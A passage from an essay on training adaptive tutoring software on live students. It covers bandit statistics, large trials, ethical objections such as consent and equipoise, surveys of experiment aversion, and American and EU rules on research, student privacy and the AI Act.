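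The ratings are the larger problem. In the Turkish trial, students who had learned less with a chatbot did not notice, and people may like a worked solution because it saves them effort. The algorithm identified which help these students preferred, but it is unknown whether the 60 who got the worked solution learned more or less than they would have from a hint.

The instructors liked the system and told Williams and colleagues that they would be more willing to run experiments if their current students could benefit. *Opportunities for Adaptive Experiments to Enable Continuous Improvement in Computer Science Education* (2023) describes one way to slow the algorithm down, a burn-in period in which the first students get each version with equal probability. This guards against favoring a version that does well early by chance, but it gives the weaker version to more of those first students.

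Another way to reduce early mistakes is to train the algorithm on existing data before it teaches live students. In *Raising Student Completion Rates with Adaptive Curriculum and Contextual Bandits*, Belfer, Kochmar and Serban (2022) trained a bandit on the records of thousands of students, then let it keep learning as new students used it. In a randomized trial, students with this tutor completed more exercises and were more engaged than those with other systems. The tutor was also rewarded for completion, so the result shows that the method can achieve its goal, but is weaker evidence of how much the students learned.

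### Good for current students, bad for firm conclusions

A bandit moves students away from the weaker version, so it collects less evidence about that version. Rafferty, Ying and Williams (2019), in *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments*, used simulations to study the effects of this. They compared Thompson sampling with the usual practice of splitting students evenly for one trial and then choosing one version for all later students. The table shows the share of all students who received the worse version when the two versions differed by what psychologists call a moderate amount (for example, success rates of 35% and 65%).

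| Students in total, as a multiple of one ordinary trial | Thompson sampling throughout | Even split, then whichever did better | Even split, then a switch only if the difference is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 25% | 30% |
| 6 | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| 11 | 2% | 5% | 14% |

The practice in the last column is common among schools and software companies, and it is the worst for students. When a trial just misses significance, the school keeps whatever it had before, which is the worse version half the time. Even over eleven times as many students, Thompson sampling gives the worse version to fewer people than an ordinary trial does in its only round. On these figures, the objection that exploration sacrifices early students applies more strongly to a traditional experiment than to a bandit.

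Thompson sampling is less reliable than an ordinary trial at detecting real differences. In simulations with pass-or-fail outcomes and enough students for an ordinary trial to detect a difference 80% of the time, Thompson sampling detected it 57% of the time. Doubling the number of students raised this to 79%. For a smaller difference, between success rates of 45% and 55%, Williams and colleagues found a similar drop, from 81% to 56% with 785 simulated students.

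Thompson sampling also produces more false positives. In simulations by Williams and colleagues where the two versions were equally good, an ordinary trial wrongly identified one as better 5% of the time, compared with 13% for Thompson sampling. If one version has an unlucky start, the algorithm stops offering it, so no later results can correct the early ones. This doesn't harm the students in the experiment, since the versions are equally good, but a school could later rewrite its course because of a difference that doesn't exist.

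This can get far worse when the mix of students changes during an experiment. Students who do their homework early may differ from those who leave it to the last evening. Rafferty and colleagues simulated classes in which stronger students tended to come later. Whichever version was ahead by chance received most of the strong students, and its lead grew. In the most extreme case, two identical versions appeared to differ in 95% of simulated experiments. When the stronger students came first, false alarms became rarer. Researchers running a tutor on an open platform can seldom control which students arrive when, as Ruan and colleagues found with their rolling recruitment.

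Rafferty and colleagues also replayed ten real experiments from ASSISTments, an online homework platform. Thompson sampling would have improved the average result in eight of them, but only slightly, because the versions hardly differed.

### Random help on a very large scale

The largest study gives the best measure of how much students lose during a long period of random choices, although it did not use live training in the strict sense. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, worked with six online science courses for middle and high schools from CK-12, an American non-profit. For several months, whenever a student gave a wrong answer, the system picked at random from the help that experts had prepared for that question, such as a hint, some definitions or a paragraph from the lesson. For some questions, it might also offer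 nothing. It did this 23.8 million times, for about a million students. The researchers then used the results to train a policy that gives everyone the most effective help for each question.

The researchers then compared the learned policy with random choice of help in 166,000 new practice sessions. In biology, 71.2% of sessions reached the target of ten correct answers with the learned policy and 67.6% with random help. In the other five courses, the gap was between 1 and 4 percentage points. If the biology gap was the same during the months of random choices, about 46,000 more of that course's 1.27 million sessions would have reached the target with the policy later learned from them.

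This regret is measured against a policy that did not exist yet. Compared with getting no help at all, the students did slightly better. In biology, the average piece of help raised success on the second try by 6 percentage points and completion of the session by 0.6 points. Some pieces did harm, however. On a question about cell membranes, 31% of students got the second try right without help. One expert-written hint raised that to 69%, while another lowered it to 26%. A fixed tutor that happened to use the second hint would have gone on using it for years, so not experimenting can also harm students.

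Even this much data revealed immediate effects far more often than effects over a whole session. Schmucker and colleagues analyzed only questions with at least 100 results for each kind of help. The kinds of help differed significantly in second-try success for about 70% of those questions, but in how well students did over the whole session for only 11%. The effect of one hint is hard to detect among everything else that happens in a session. A tutor with fewer students learns very little. In a 2022 trial that Schmucker and colleagues cite, a bandit averaged 6.5 results for each piece of help and did only slightly better than random choice.

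### How large a loss could go unnoticed

The same arithmetic applies to detecting harm. Even if all of the first 100 learners in the Amazon course finished, their average gain has a margin of error of about 0.2 SD, roughly the size of the loss that GPT Base caused in Turkey. Completion in that group could also have been several percentage points lower without standing out from normal variation. A longer-lasting loss would have been easier to see, because the margin shrinks to about 0.1 SD for the first 500 learners. The level line is therefore good evidence that early learners as a whole did not do much worse than later ones, but weak evidence about the very first learners.

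If the first 50 children with the monster guide had learned nothing, comparing them with all 68 children without a guide would probably not have shown a significant loss. The margin of error for that comparison is about 0.6 points on the eight-point test, and the children without a guide gained only 0.44 points.

These trials are therefore reasonable evidence against a large average loss when a tutor starts cautiously and chooses among expert-written materials. They can't rule out losses of 0.1 or 0.2 SD among the earliest students, or larger losses in a small group of students. They were also short. The Amazon course took an afternoon, the volume problem a single sitting and the reading app five weeks, and in all three the last test came as soon as the teaching ended. None of these results would show whether a student who missed a prerequisite in October struggled in the spring because of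 it.

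## The ethical objections to experimenting on students, and the replies

A school that lets a tutor learn on its pupils accepts a risk on their behalf, since the trials so far can't rule out a modest loss among early students. Critics can object that this is unfair to the first students, that pupils have not really agreed to it, that a teacher's own plan is better than chance, and that a school owes each pupil its best effort now. An objection that rules out one tutor design may barely apply to another.

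### Fairness to the first students

Early students bear the risk of exploration, while later ones get most of the benefit. If nobody should bear a risk for other people's benefit without agreeing to it or getting something in return, live training seems unfair to the students who enrol first.

The best reply is that these students do get something in return. Their textbooks and exercises are better because teachers tried earlier versions on earlier pupils, and some of those versions were bad. Patients also take drugs that were tested on earlier patients. A pupil who benefits from past trials has little justification for refusing a small part in the next one. Reich (2018) gives a precedent in *Five Answers About EdTech Experiments*. Since 1969, the United States has required a small fraction of students each year to sit the tests of the National Assessment of Educational Progress to inform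 education policy. But a test only takes up some of a student's time, whereas an exploring tutor changes what she learns.

This reply is convincing when the burden is small and falls on students roughly at random. Suppose a platform teaches 100,000 students, the first 1,000 lose 0.1 SD, and each of the others gains 0.02 SD. A student who did not know whether she would be among the first 1,000 could expect to gain almost 0.02 SD, so she would have reason to accept the arrangement. But the reply fails if a small school revises its course before the tutor has finished learning, because there are no later students to benefit.

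Even on the large platform, the average does not show how gains and losses are distributed among students. Thousands of gains too small to notice do not obviously justify one student failing an exam she would otherwise have passed, so a fair arrangement also needs a limit on what any single student can lose.

The lottery may also be unfair, since a company might offer its unfinished tutor free to schools that could not afford the finished one. It is hard to say in general whether this wrongs their pupils. Where a school has no qualified mathematics teacher, even a clumsy tutor may be an improvement. But these pupils are also less likely to have someone at home who can teach them a prerequisite they missed. The evidence is mixed too. First-generation students seemed to lose most in the Maryland trial, while the weakest children seemed to gain most from the monster guide.

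Whether the experiment is fair depends largely on who gets the finished tutor. If the pilot schools can keep it for free, younger children in the same community at least benefit from the risk their pupils took. If the company instead sells it only to richer districts, poor pupils have borne the risk of developing a product they will never use.

Families can produce the same result without intending to. Parents who know that a tutor improves with use have a reason to let other people's children go first. Those who read the school's letter and can afford an alternative will wait, so the early group will contain more children whose parents could neither read the letter nor afford an alternative. Choosing the first classes by lot would avoid this, as long as families can't easily switch.

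### Consent when attendance is compulsory

Medical researchers can answer much of the fairness objection by pointing out that their participants volunteered, but schools usually can't. Pupils are minors, the law requires them to attend, and the teacher chooses the software. A child may also worry that refusing to use it will annoy the teacher who marks her work. If it is wrong to put someone at risk for others' benefit without her free agreement, and a pupil in class can't freely agree, then live training wrongs her even if it doesn't harm her.

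The usual remedy is parental consent, or an opt-out, which is easier to arrange and includes a child unless a parent objects. Both help because a parent cares about the particular child, does not depend on the teacher for marks, and may know that the child is about to sit an entrance exam. Writing to parents also forces the school to work out what the tutor may do and what will happen if the results are poor.

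But a parent's agreement doesn't show that the child agrees, so a school should ask older pupils as well. An opt-out also counts silence as agreement, even from parents who never saw the letter or couldn't read the language it was in. And parents are only free to refuse if their child gets proper baseline instruction instead, because a child who spends the lesson alone with a worksheet is worse off for their decision.

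Informed consent is harder in live training than in an ordinary trial because the tutor's policy changes during the year. At the start, the school can tell parents what the tutor is allowed to choose from, but not what it will choose for their child. Consent therefore means more when the list of options is short and a parent can judge every item on it, as with the owl's three responses to a mistake, than when the tutor can arrange hundreds of exercises in any order.

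Asking for consent can also make the results less useful. Vogt, Heck and colleagues point out in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* that a trial limited to people who opt in is less informative about a measure meant for everyone. A tutor trained on children whose parents opted in may suit other children less well. In separate work, the same researchers found that many people object to such experiments even when told that the organizers will ask for consent.

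Reich replies to the objection as a whole by pointing out that schools already compel students to go through every new course, textbook revision and software update without asking them first. But compulsion can also be a reason for extra care. Schools are justified in compelling children to attend largely because the lessons are for the children's own good. Trying one of two sensible hints fits that purpose well enough, but assigning months of nearly random exercises does not.

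### The Pearson messages

The education publisher Pearson drew a reaction in 2018 over an experiment it had run on students without telling them. *Pearson Tests Growth-Mindset Messages in Software* (Herold, 2018) describes the experiment, which involved more than 9,000 students at 165 American colleges and universities who used MyLab Programming, a program for introductory computer science courses. Pearson randomly assigned colleges to three versions of the program. One had added messages that presented ability as something that grows with practice, such as "No one is born a great programmer." Another had messages that prepared students for repeated failure, such as "Some students tried this question 26 times!" The third had no such messages. Pearson did not ask the colleges or the students for consent.

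Students without messages attempted 212 problems, compared with 174 for those who read about practice and 156 for those who read about other students' attempts. The researchers had expected the opposite. But students who read about practice completed more of the problems they started and were more likely to eventually solve a problem they first got wrong. Kristen DiCerbo, Pearson's head of learning research, said instructors used the software in different ways, which may have affected the numbers.

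When the results came out, critics attacked the company and its share price fell. Pearson replied that the test was a minor product update, that it had collected no information identifying individual students, and that federal guidelines do not require consent for research on normal educational practice. DiCerbo argued that testing the messages in real classes was more informative than running a laboratory study or adding them for everyone without checking their effect. Ben Williamson, who studies the use of data in education, worried that companies were running psychological experiments on students who might not know about them.

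The students were adults and a few encouraging sentences carried little risk, so the stronger objection is to the experiment's secrecy. Pearson could easily have told 165 colleges, and any that disliked the idea could have declined. Telling each student is harder, because a message meant to make students persist may stop working once they know its purpose. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends explaining the experiment to participants afterwards when advance notice would spoil it.

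A school whose tutoring software learns from its pupils has less excuse for secrecy, because a hint about common denominators probably works just as well on a pupil who knows the software is still learning which hints work best. Telling pupils only afterwards is also a poor fit for live training, which may have no end date.

### Is the teacher's order better than chance?

Medical ethicists use the word *equipoise* for real uncertainty among experts about which of two treatments is better. Many of them consider it unethical to randomly assign patients to a treatment that experts already know is worse than the usual one. Applied to tutoring, the argument is that teachers already know a planned sequence is better than the near-random choices a tutor makes from a cold start. On this view, uncertainty about how good the tutor will eventually become doesn't justify giving the first students the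 worse option.

This is the strongest of the four objections for a mathematics course in which each topic builds on the last. Competent teachers already know to teach common denominators before adding fractions, so no school needs an experiment to test the reverse order.

The objection fails when experts wrote every option, approved each one for a pupil in this situation, and can't tell which is best. If they expect the same result from each option, they must expect it from a random choice too, so the student loses nothing that anyone knew how to give her. Experts wrote both hints for the CK-12 question about cell membranes, but one turned out to help and the other to do harm. Choosing between them at random would still have been better, on average, than giving no help.

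The words "for a pupil in this situation" matter because experts can approve each of twelve activities and still reject most of the orders in which a tutor might set them. This mattered little in the Amazon course, where the activities did not depend on one another. In a course with strict prerequisites, approving the exercises separately does not create equipoise about their order, so the designer has to remove the orders that experts would reject before the tutor starts choosing.

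Equipoise usually means uncertainty in the expert community as a whole, since otherwise one confident person could block any comparison. For example, a teacher may be sure that worked solutions are best for her class while her colleagues are equally sure that hints are. But even full equipoise does not make the options interchangeable for every pupil. Two kinds of quiz may produce the same average score, yet the one with a clock on the screen may make an anxious child miserable. The child's parents can reasonably refuse it, so an opt-out is needed even under equipoise.

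### What a teacher owes the pupil in front of her

The fourth objection concerns motive as well as results. A teacher has a duty to do what she thinks best for each pupil now. An exploring tutor sometimes chooses a lower-rated action to collect data that will mostly help someone else. A teacher who assigns her pupils to such a tutor therefore lets it do something she would not be allowed to do herself.

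Part of the answer is that good teachers explore too. A teacher who is unsure how to explain division tries one way, watches the child's face and tries another. Teachers also look after a whole class, and often spend ten minutes in a way that is not ideal for any one child.

Another reply is that an action with a low estimated value may not be a bad one. A teacher who saw the tutor's estimates after a handful of results would not feel bound to follow them, so at this stage the duty of care requires no more than equipoise does.

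Exploration is harder to justify once the evidence is good. Even at its lowest rate of exploration, the owl would have chosen an option other than the one it estimated to be best about once in nineteen choices, however long it had been learning. That may still be acceptable for a new hint. But if an option has done badly with thousands of children, the tutor would be giving a child something there is good reason to think is worse for her. Unlike the equipoise objection, which is strongest on the first day, the duty-of-care objection grows stronger as the tutor learns. A designer can meet it by letting the tutor drop an option once the evidence is clear, and by letting the teacher overrule the tutor at any time.

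Commercial tutoring software raises a harder problem. A teacher who tries something new usually does so only for her pupils' benefit. A company also wants a product it can sell, and the teacher often can't see what the software is trying or why, which makes it hard for her to fulfil her duty of care.

### Ordinary teaching is untested too

Defenders of experiments answer all four objections by arguing that schools experiment on students anyway. According to Reich, every teacher and publisher changes something from year to year, and we would call one who never tried to improve negligent. Even when a company gives everybody a new feature, last year's students went without it, so some students are always at a disadvantage. But a randomized comparison within one year shows whether the feature helped, while a comparison between two years mixes its effect with everything else that changed. If rules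 made running a careful trial harder than making an untested change, students would face the same risks and nobody would learn whether the change worked.

Schools already make many changes carelessly. Gaines (2026), in *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy*, reports that teachers are planning lessons with AI and that chatbots in some American districts give students feedback, although research on how AI can help students is extremely limited. A district that gives such a chatbot to every class takes a larger risk than one that gives it to half its classes and compares their exam results with those of the other half.

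Reich is right about options that a school would be willing to give to everybody. If a publisher may give all its students either version A or version B, it is hard to see why giving each version to half of them is worse. Exploration by an untrained tutor often falls outside this argument. No publisher would print a textbook with its chapters in random order, so a tutor that teaches them that way can't be defended as doing openly what publishers already do. Such a tutor also differs from a teacher trying a new idea, who expects it to work and can abandon it halfway through the lesson.

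The argument also holds only if somebody uses the results. A company that keeps its findings secret, or a school that lets a tutor learn for a year and then changes supplier, has put students at risk for very little benefit. For this reason, Reich wants publishers to share what they learn.

### Why people object to a comparison

The anger at Pearson is puzzling if comparing two options is no worse than imposing either one on everyone. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) use the case as their leading example in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. They know of nobody who had complained about the earlier software, which had no encouraging messages, and they think few would have complained if every student had got them. People objected when Pearson compared the two. Meyer and colleagues add that a company afraid of such a reaction might have skipped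 the trial and given everyone "an inferior version." The word "inferior" goes a little too far, because students with the practice messages attempted fewer problems but finished more of those they started. Pearson still needed the trial to find this out.

Sixteen studies with 5,873 people tested how common the reaction is. In the first, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that he prints it on every doctor's badge, others that he puts it on a poster in every treatment room, and others that he randomly assigns patients to one method or the other. Each person rated one decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The badge averaged 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment averaged 2.74. The pattern appeared in most of the other settings, from retirement plans to poverty relief, and among health professionals as well as the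 general public.

Participants' comments suggest several reasons, none of which explained most of the effect. In the four studies whose comments the researchers classified, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that patients had not consented or been told, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone, even though nobody had asked those patients either. About a quarter objected to experimentation itself, with phrases like "guinea pigs." Others thought the experts already knew the right answer, or should know it.

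Part of the apparent aversion to experiments may be an artefact. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) illustrate this with desserts in *Experimentation Aversion*. If 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of them, but an experiment that randomly serves one or the other is unacceptable to 60%, even though nobody dislikes experiments themselves. In the original study closest to schools, on ways to improve teachers' well-being, 12% objected to one policy, 28% to the other and 32% to the test. If different people disliked the two policies, 40% had a reason to object to the test, so a special aversion to experiments isn't needed to explain the result. For seven of the nine scenarios, Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how people would have rated the policy they liked less. The average was 3.44, practically the same as the 3.48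 for the experiment. They thought the wording of the other two scenarios made the experiment look worse for separate reasons.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asked each of 1,955 participants about all three options. In four of five scenarios, people rated the experiment lower on average than whichever policy they liked less. Across all five, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert example can't explain. But 37% ranked the experiment as the best of the three options. The aversion is therefore real, but only a minority have it, and another large group prefers to test first.

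Later work has mostly shown that experiment aversion depends heavily on the details. Mažar and two colleagues (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reproduced the effect when they repeated an original study exactly, but not in six altered versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the new versions changed several things at once, making it impossible to tell which change mattered, and that some of the measures did show the effect. Their criticism is fair, since the altered versions show that the effect is fragile but not why. Vogt and colleagues surveyed 2,909 members of the public and 2,149 clinicians during the pandemic and found that between 28% and 57% rated an experiment below both of the options it compared, depending on the scenario. Average aversion was close to zero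 when the experiment compared ways to reopen schools.

People also answer differently when asked what they would do rather than what is most moral. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a scheme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% said that a randomized test of two ways to run the scheme was the most moral choice, but 61% of those asked what they would do chose the test. When the decision could really affect 200 households, 72% chose it. Participants in this last group could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want good data. They were also choosing for strangers, and parents choosing for their own children might be less willing to choose a test.

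Fischer, Grewenig and colleagues (2023), in *The E-Word*, found that 75% of Germans wanted small-scale tests of education reforms before nationwide adoption, and 14% were opposed. Adding the word "experiments" to the question made no difference overall. But the wording favored testing, because it compared reforms to new medicines and did not mention random assignment. Nova SBE Public Policy Institute's *Who's afraid of policy experiments?* (2025) describes a survey of 2,114 Dutch voters, who rated an experiment above both immediate adoption and no change for four of six policies. Support was strongest among people without a firm opinion of the policy, who seem to apply something like equipoise in wanting a test when they don't know the answer.

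None of these surveys measured parents' views of a tutor that learns from their children, so they are only a rough guide to how parents would react, and no survey can settle whether an experiment is right. They do help to separate two kinds of complaint. If a parent would accept either hint for the whole class but objects to comparing them, her view is hard to defend, and an explanation may change her mind. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a site for medical researchers, suggests telling patients plainly that nobody knows which treatment is better and asking whether they would help to find out. If a parent objects because one of the options is bad, that option should be removed.

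### Is adaptive assignment more ethical?

Supporters of bandit algorithms argue that a school that has to experiment ought to use adaptive assignment, because it gives the worse version to fewer students than a fixed trial does. Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data*, count better outcomes for participants among the benefits of adaptive experiments. The simulations by Rafferty and colleagues suggest the same benefit.

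One might object that this favors students who arrive later. If the two lessons have pass rates of 70% and 55%, a fixed trial with an even split gives every student a 62.5% chance of passing. An algorithm that starts with an even split and later sends 80% of students to the better lesson gives the first students the same chance and later students a 67% chance. This is less equal, but the first students do no worse on average than in a fixed trial, so equality is a poor reason to make the later students worse off.

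The claim is sound, but it compares only two ways of running an experiment. If the school already teaches the better lesson, both leave some students worse off than they would be without an experiment. The school still has to keep each student's possible loss small, tell families what it is doing and let them refuse. It should also tell them that the odds of being assigned each lesson change over time, which parents would not guess from the word "trial."

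Adaptive assignment can also weaken the justification for the experiment. Bibaut and colleagues note that it makes the data harder to analyze, and bandits miss more real differences than an even split with the same number of students. If later students' gains justify the risk to earlier ones, a method less likely to find the right answer has less justification. This matters little if the tutor will keep learning for years, but much more if a school plans to stop after one term and rewrite its course.

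An adaptive experiment is less ethical than a fixed trial when it optimizes the wrong reward. In the Turkish school, a bandit that learned from practice scores would have moved nearly every student from books to GPT Base. A fixed trial would have left half the students with their books, and the harm would have shown up in the exam at the end.

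## What research rules and education law require

A company that trains a tutoring system on pupils often has no legal duty to tell them or their parents about the experiment. In the United States, the duties depend largely on who pays for the work, what it is for and whose data it uses. The European Union has a law on AI systems themselves, but it may not cover ordinary tutoring systems.

### When American law treats a tutor as research

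The Common Rule, the main American rule on research with people, applies to research that a federal agency conducts or funds. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", which roughly means knowledge useful beyond the project itself. If such a project interacts with people or uses identifiable private information about them, an ethics board normally must approve it first. For children, the researchers usually also need a parent's permission and the agreement of any child old enough to give it.

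A professor who uses a federal grant to find out how a tutor should order fractions exercises is therefore doing research under the rule. A company that trains the same tutor on the same children with its own money usually is not, both because no federal agency is paying and because the company wants a better product rather than generalizable knowledge. The federal office that oversees the rule has advised that a plan to publish does not by itself turn quality improvement into research.

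Many universities apply the federal rule to all their research, so a company with a university partner may still need an ethics board's review even if it funds the research itself. Since 2002, Maryland has required all research on people in the state to follow the rule, whoever pays for it. But in most states a pupil's legal protection depends on who funds the tutor, even though the funding doesn't affect her risk. Pearson relied on the rule's treatment of normal educational practice to defend its test of encouraging messages, but if Pearson itself paid for the test, the rule probably did not apply.

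### The exemption for normal educational practice

Even federally funded research can avoid full review under an exemption, 45 CFR 46.104(d)(1). According to the University of Michigan's *Tip Sheet* (2024), the research must take place in an ordinary educational setting and involve normal educational practices. It must also be unlikely to reduce students' chances of learning what the course requires, or to harm the assessment of teachers. Most comparisons of teaching techniques or curricula qualify. The condition about students' chances of learning is fairly recent, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) did not include it.

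The federal rule does not require consent for exempt projects, although a university may still ask for it. The exemption matters especially in schools because a separate exemption for harmless behavioral experiments covers only adults.

The rule does not define "normal educational practices". Fresno State's *Educational Settings Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) interprets the phrase to mean established teaching methods, curriculum content and commonly accepted ways of managing a classroom. That is one university's guidance, but it is a reasonable test for three kinds of tutor.

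For example, an untrained policy might replace the teacher's plan for a term of fractions and begin by setting exercises in random order. No established teaching method does this. It is also likely to reduce pupils' opportunity to learn, because they would meet some topics before learning the prerequisites and might not reach others at all. An ethics board would have good reason to refuse the exemption, and the project could then go ahead only after a proper review and normally with parents' permission.

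The answer could be different if the same tutor ran ten minutes of extra practice a week on topics the teacher had already covered. Some of the practice would be wasted, but the pupils would still get all their lessons. The condition concerns the opportunity to learn, so a board could accept this even if better exercises might have raised a few test scores.

A policy that chooses among approved exercises has a much stronger claim to the exemption. If teachers have judged every option suitable for a pupil at that point in the course, any choice the tutor makes is normal practice, and the board can inspect the whole list. One of the expert-written hints in the CK-12 trial turned out to be harmful, but this would not have disqualified the trial from the exemption, because nobody had reason to expect the harm. Once the results are clear, though, giving pupils that hint is likely to harm them.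 The board makes its decision before the trial, but a live-trained policy keeps changing afterwards. Researchers can therefore ask the board to approve both the list of options and a rule for dropping bad ones, and should return to the board if they later want to add options.

A frozen policy under trial is the easiest of the three to assess. It resembles a new textbook, and the board can look at the sequences it would give to typical pupils, which will not change. Assigning classes at random does not rule out the exemption. But a frozen policy can be harmful, as GPT Base was in the Turkish trial. An American researcher hoping to repeat that trial over a whole semester would now find it hard to argue that harm was unlikely.

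The rule does not specify how large a loss counts as an adverse impact. A board that accepts a possible loss of 0.1 SD in a two-week unit might reasonably reject it in a year-long course, and another board might reject both.

### Training on pupils' records

A developer who trains a tutor on recorded data still needs permission to use the records. Researchers covered by the Common Rule can often use another exemption if they record the data without identifying anyone. Privacy law applies separately and also covers companies.

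The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) covers schools and colleges that receive money from the US Education Department. They may disclose identifiable student records only with written consent or under one of the law's exceptions. A parent gives this consent until the student turns 18 or enters college.

Tutoring companies often rely on the exception for school officials. It lets a contractor see student records if the contractor does a job that school staff would otherwise do and uses the records only for that job, and if the school keeps direct control over their use. Choosing a pupil's next exercise from her earlier answers clearly qualifies. Using her answers to update the tutoring policy used for her classmates probably does too, since her school benefits. It is much less clear that the company can use them to train a product for other schools.

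A developer might use the exception for studies that improve instruction. The study must be for the school or on its behalf, under a written agreement that sets out its purpose, scope and length. The developer must destroy the identifiable records when the study no longer needs them. This exception suits a district that wants a better mathematics tutor and is willing to supply its logs, but it is a poor fit for a company that wants to collect as much data as possible and decide later how to use it.

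FERPA does not restrict records that no longer identify anyone, but removing names may not be enough. A tutor learns from long sequences of dated answers, and a classmate who remembers which week a girl was ill might recognize her log. The school or company has to consider what other information people could reasonably use to identify a student. For education research, the school or company can replace each name with a code, so that the tutor can still learn from one student's progress through a course.

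The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13. It would apply to an American version of the reading-app owl, but not to a tutor that only high schools use. Before collecting a child's data, a company generally has to tell parents what it will collect and get their consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has long allowed schools to consent for parents if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes.

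It is uncertain whether improving the tutor counts as such a purpose. In 2024, the FTC proposed a rule that would have let companies use the data to improve the service a school had authorized, but it left this out of the amendments it adopted in 2025. A company that trains a tutor under a school's consent therefore relies on informal guidance that does not clearly settle the question.

The 2025 amendments also set stricter limits, most of which companies had to meet by April 2026. A company now needs separate parental consent to pass a child's data to another company, unless the service can't work without sharing it. The FTC explained that training AI doesn't normally qualify for this exception. The amendments also ban keeping children's data indefinitely, so a company can't store old logs in case it later wants to train on them.

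A tutoring company that breaks these rules could have to delete the policy it trained on student data. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the classroom platform Edmodo required the company to delete any models or algorithms it had built with children's data collected without proper consent.

### Is a tutor high-risk under the EU's AI Act?

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the text as it has stood since July 2026. The text lists four educational uses: admitting or assigning students, evaluating learning outcomes, deciding what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluation counts even when the results "are used to steer the learning process". Taken literally,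 this describes an adaptive tutor that marks an answer and picks the next exercise.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, takes a narrower view in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026). The draft distinguishes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from continuous feedback that helps a student improve. Only the first would be high-risk. The draft specifically places adaptive learning systems and intelligent tutoring systems outside the category.

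This makes sense as policy, because a badly chosen exercise does less damage than a wrong final grade. It fits the wording of the law less well, since a tutor steers learning whether or not anyone gets a grade. The draft even lists choosing remedial lessons as a possible use of an evaluation. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline, and invited comments until 23 June. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

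A tutor can also become high-risk because of how its maker intends schools to use it. The European Commission's page of examples, *Education and vocational training*, lists as high-risk a learning assistant whose reports help teachers decide grades. A tool that places new students in beginner or advanced classes is also high-risk. A company that wants to stay outside the category should therefore not market its tutor's mastery scores as a basis for grades. The Act's exceptions for minor tasks would probably not help, because they do not cover a listed system that profiles people, and estimating a pupil's ability from her answers may well count as profiling.

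A separate rule bans every tutoring system in EU schools from inferring pupils' emotions, for example from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. So a developer can't reward a policy for making children look interested, even if their expressions would reveal boredom sooner than a test.

### Testing on real people in the EU

A company can test a high-risk system on real people before releasing it, but only under the strict conditions in *Article 60*, reproduced in full by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The national authority must approve the test plan, but if it doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. The test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, participants who are vulnerable because of their age must have suitable protection, and it must be possible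 to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.

Participants must also give informed consent. *Article 61*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the company to explain the test's aims, its length and any inconvenience it may cause. The company must also tell participants that they can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. A parent acting as a pupil's legal representative could therefore withdraw the child in the middle of term.

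These conditions fit a short trial of a tutor better than open-ended live training. Even with the extension, a test could cover only one school year, and a single school would rarely have enough pupils in that time to train a tutor that plans a whole course. The reversibility requirement is also hard to apply to teaching, because a teacher can ignore the tutor's next recommendation but can't recover lessons a pupil has already spent on the wrong topic.

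The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk educational systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include many state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

A live-trained tutor changes with every update, but it would not necessarily need a new assessment each time. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, a system can keep learning after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the original assessment. A company can't predict which exercise its policy will select most often, but it can specify the options in advance. As with the American exemption, a short list of approved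 options makes live training easier to justify.

The consent rules have applied since 2 August 2026, as they were not postponed with the other duties. Since they cover only testing before release, a company could apparently avoid them until December 2027 by releasing an unfinished tutor as a product. If the Commission's narrow reading is right, most adaptive tutors are not high-risk, so the consent rules do not apply to them. The Act also exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. A university's experimental tutor could therefore be exempt too, although data-protection law and any national rules on research ethics would still apply.

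In January 2025, England's Department for Education published expectations for classroom AI that cover only generative AI, such as chatbots. It asked companies not to train on pupils' work, or use it to improve products, without permission from the copyright owner, who is usually the pupil. The department recommended asking a parent if the pupil is under 18. The expectations would apply to a chatbot that a pupil types an essay into, but not to a scheduler that only picks fractions exercises.

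### What a company can do without telling anyone

An American company that uses its own money can build simulated students and train on properly anonymized records without telling anyone. It can usually also let a tutor try approved hints on high-school pupils and learn from the results, as long as its contract with the school allows this use of the data and it does not mislead its customers. No general federal rule requires it to tell pupils that it chose some hints at random, or to publish its findings. State privacy laws and a district's own restrictions on AI may be stricter. If the pupils are under 13, the company must tell parents or the school what data it collects and how it uses them, but it may not have to describe the experiment.

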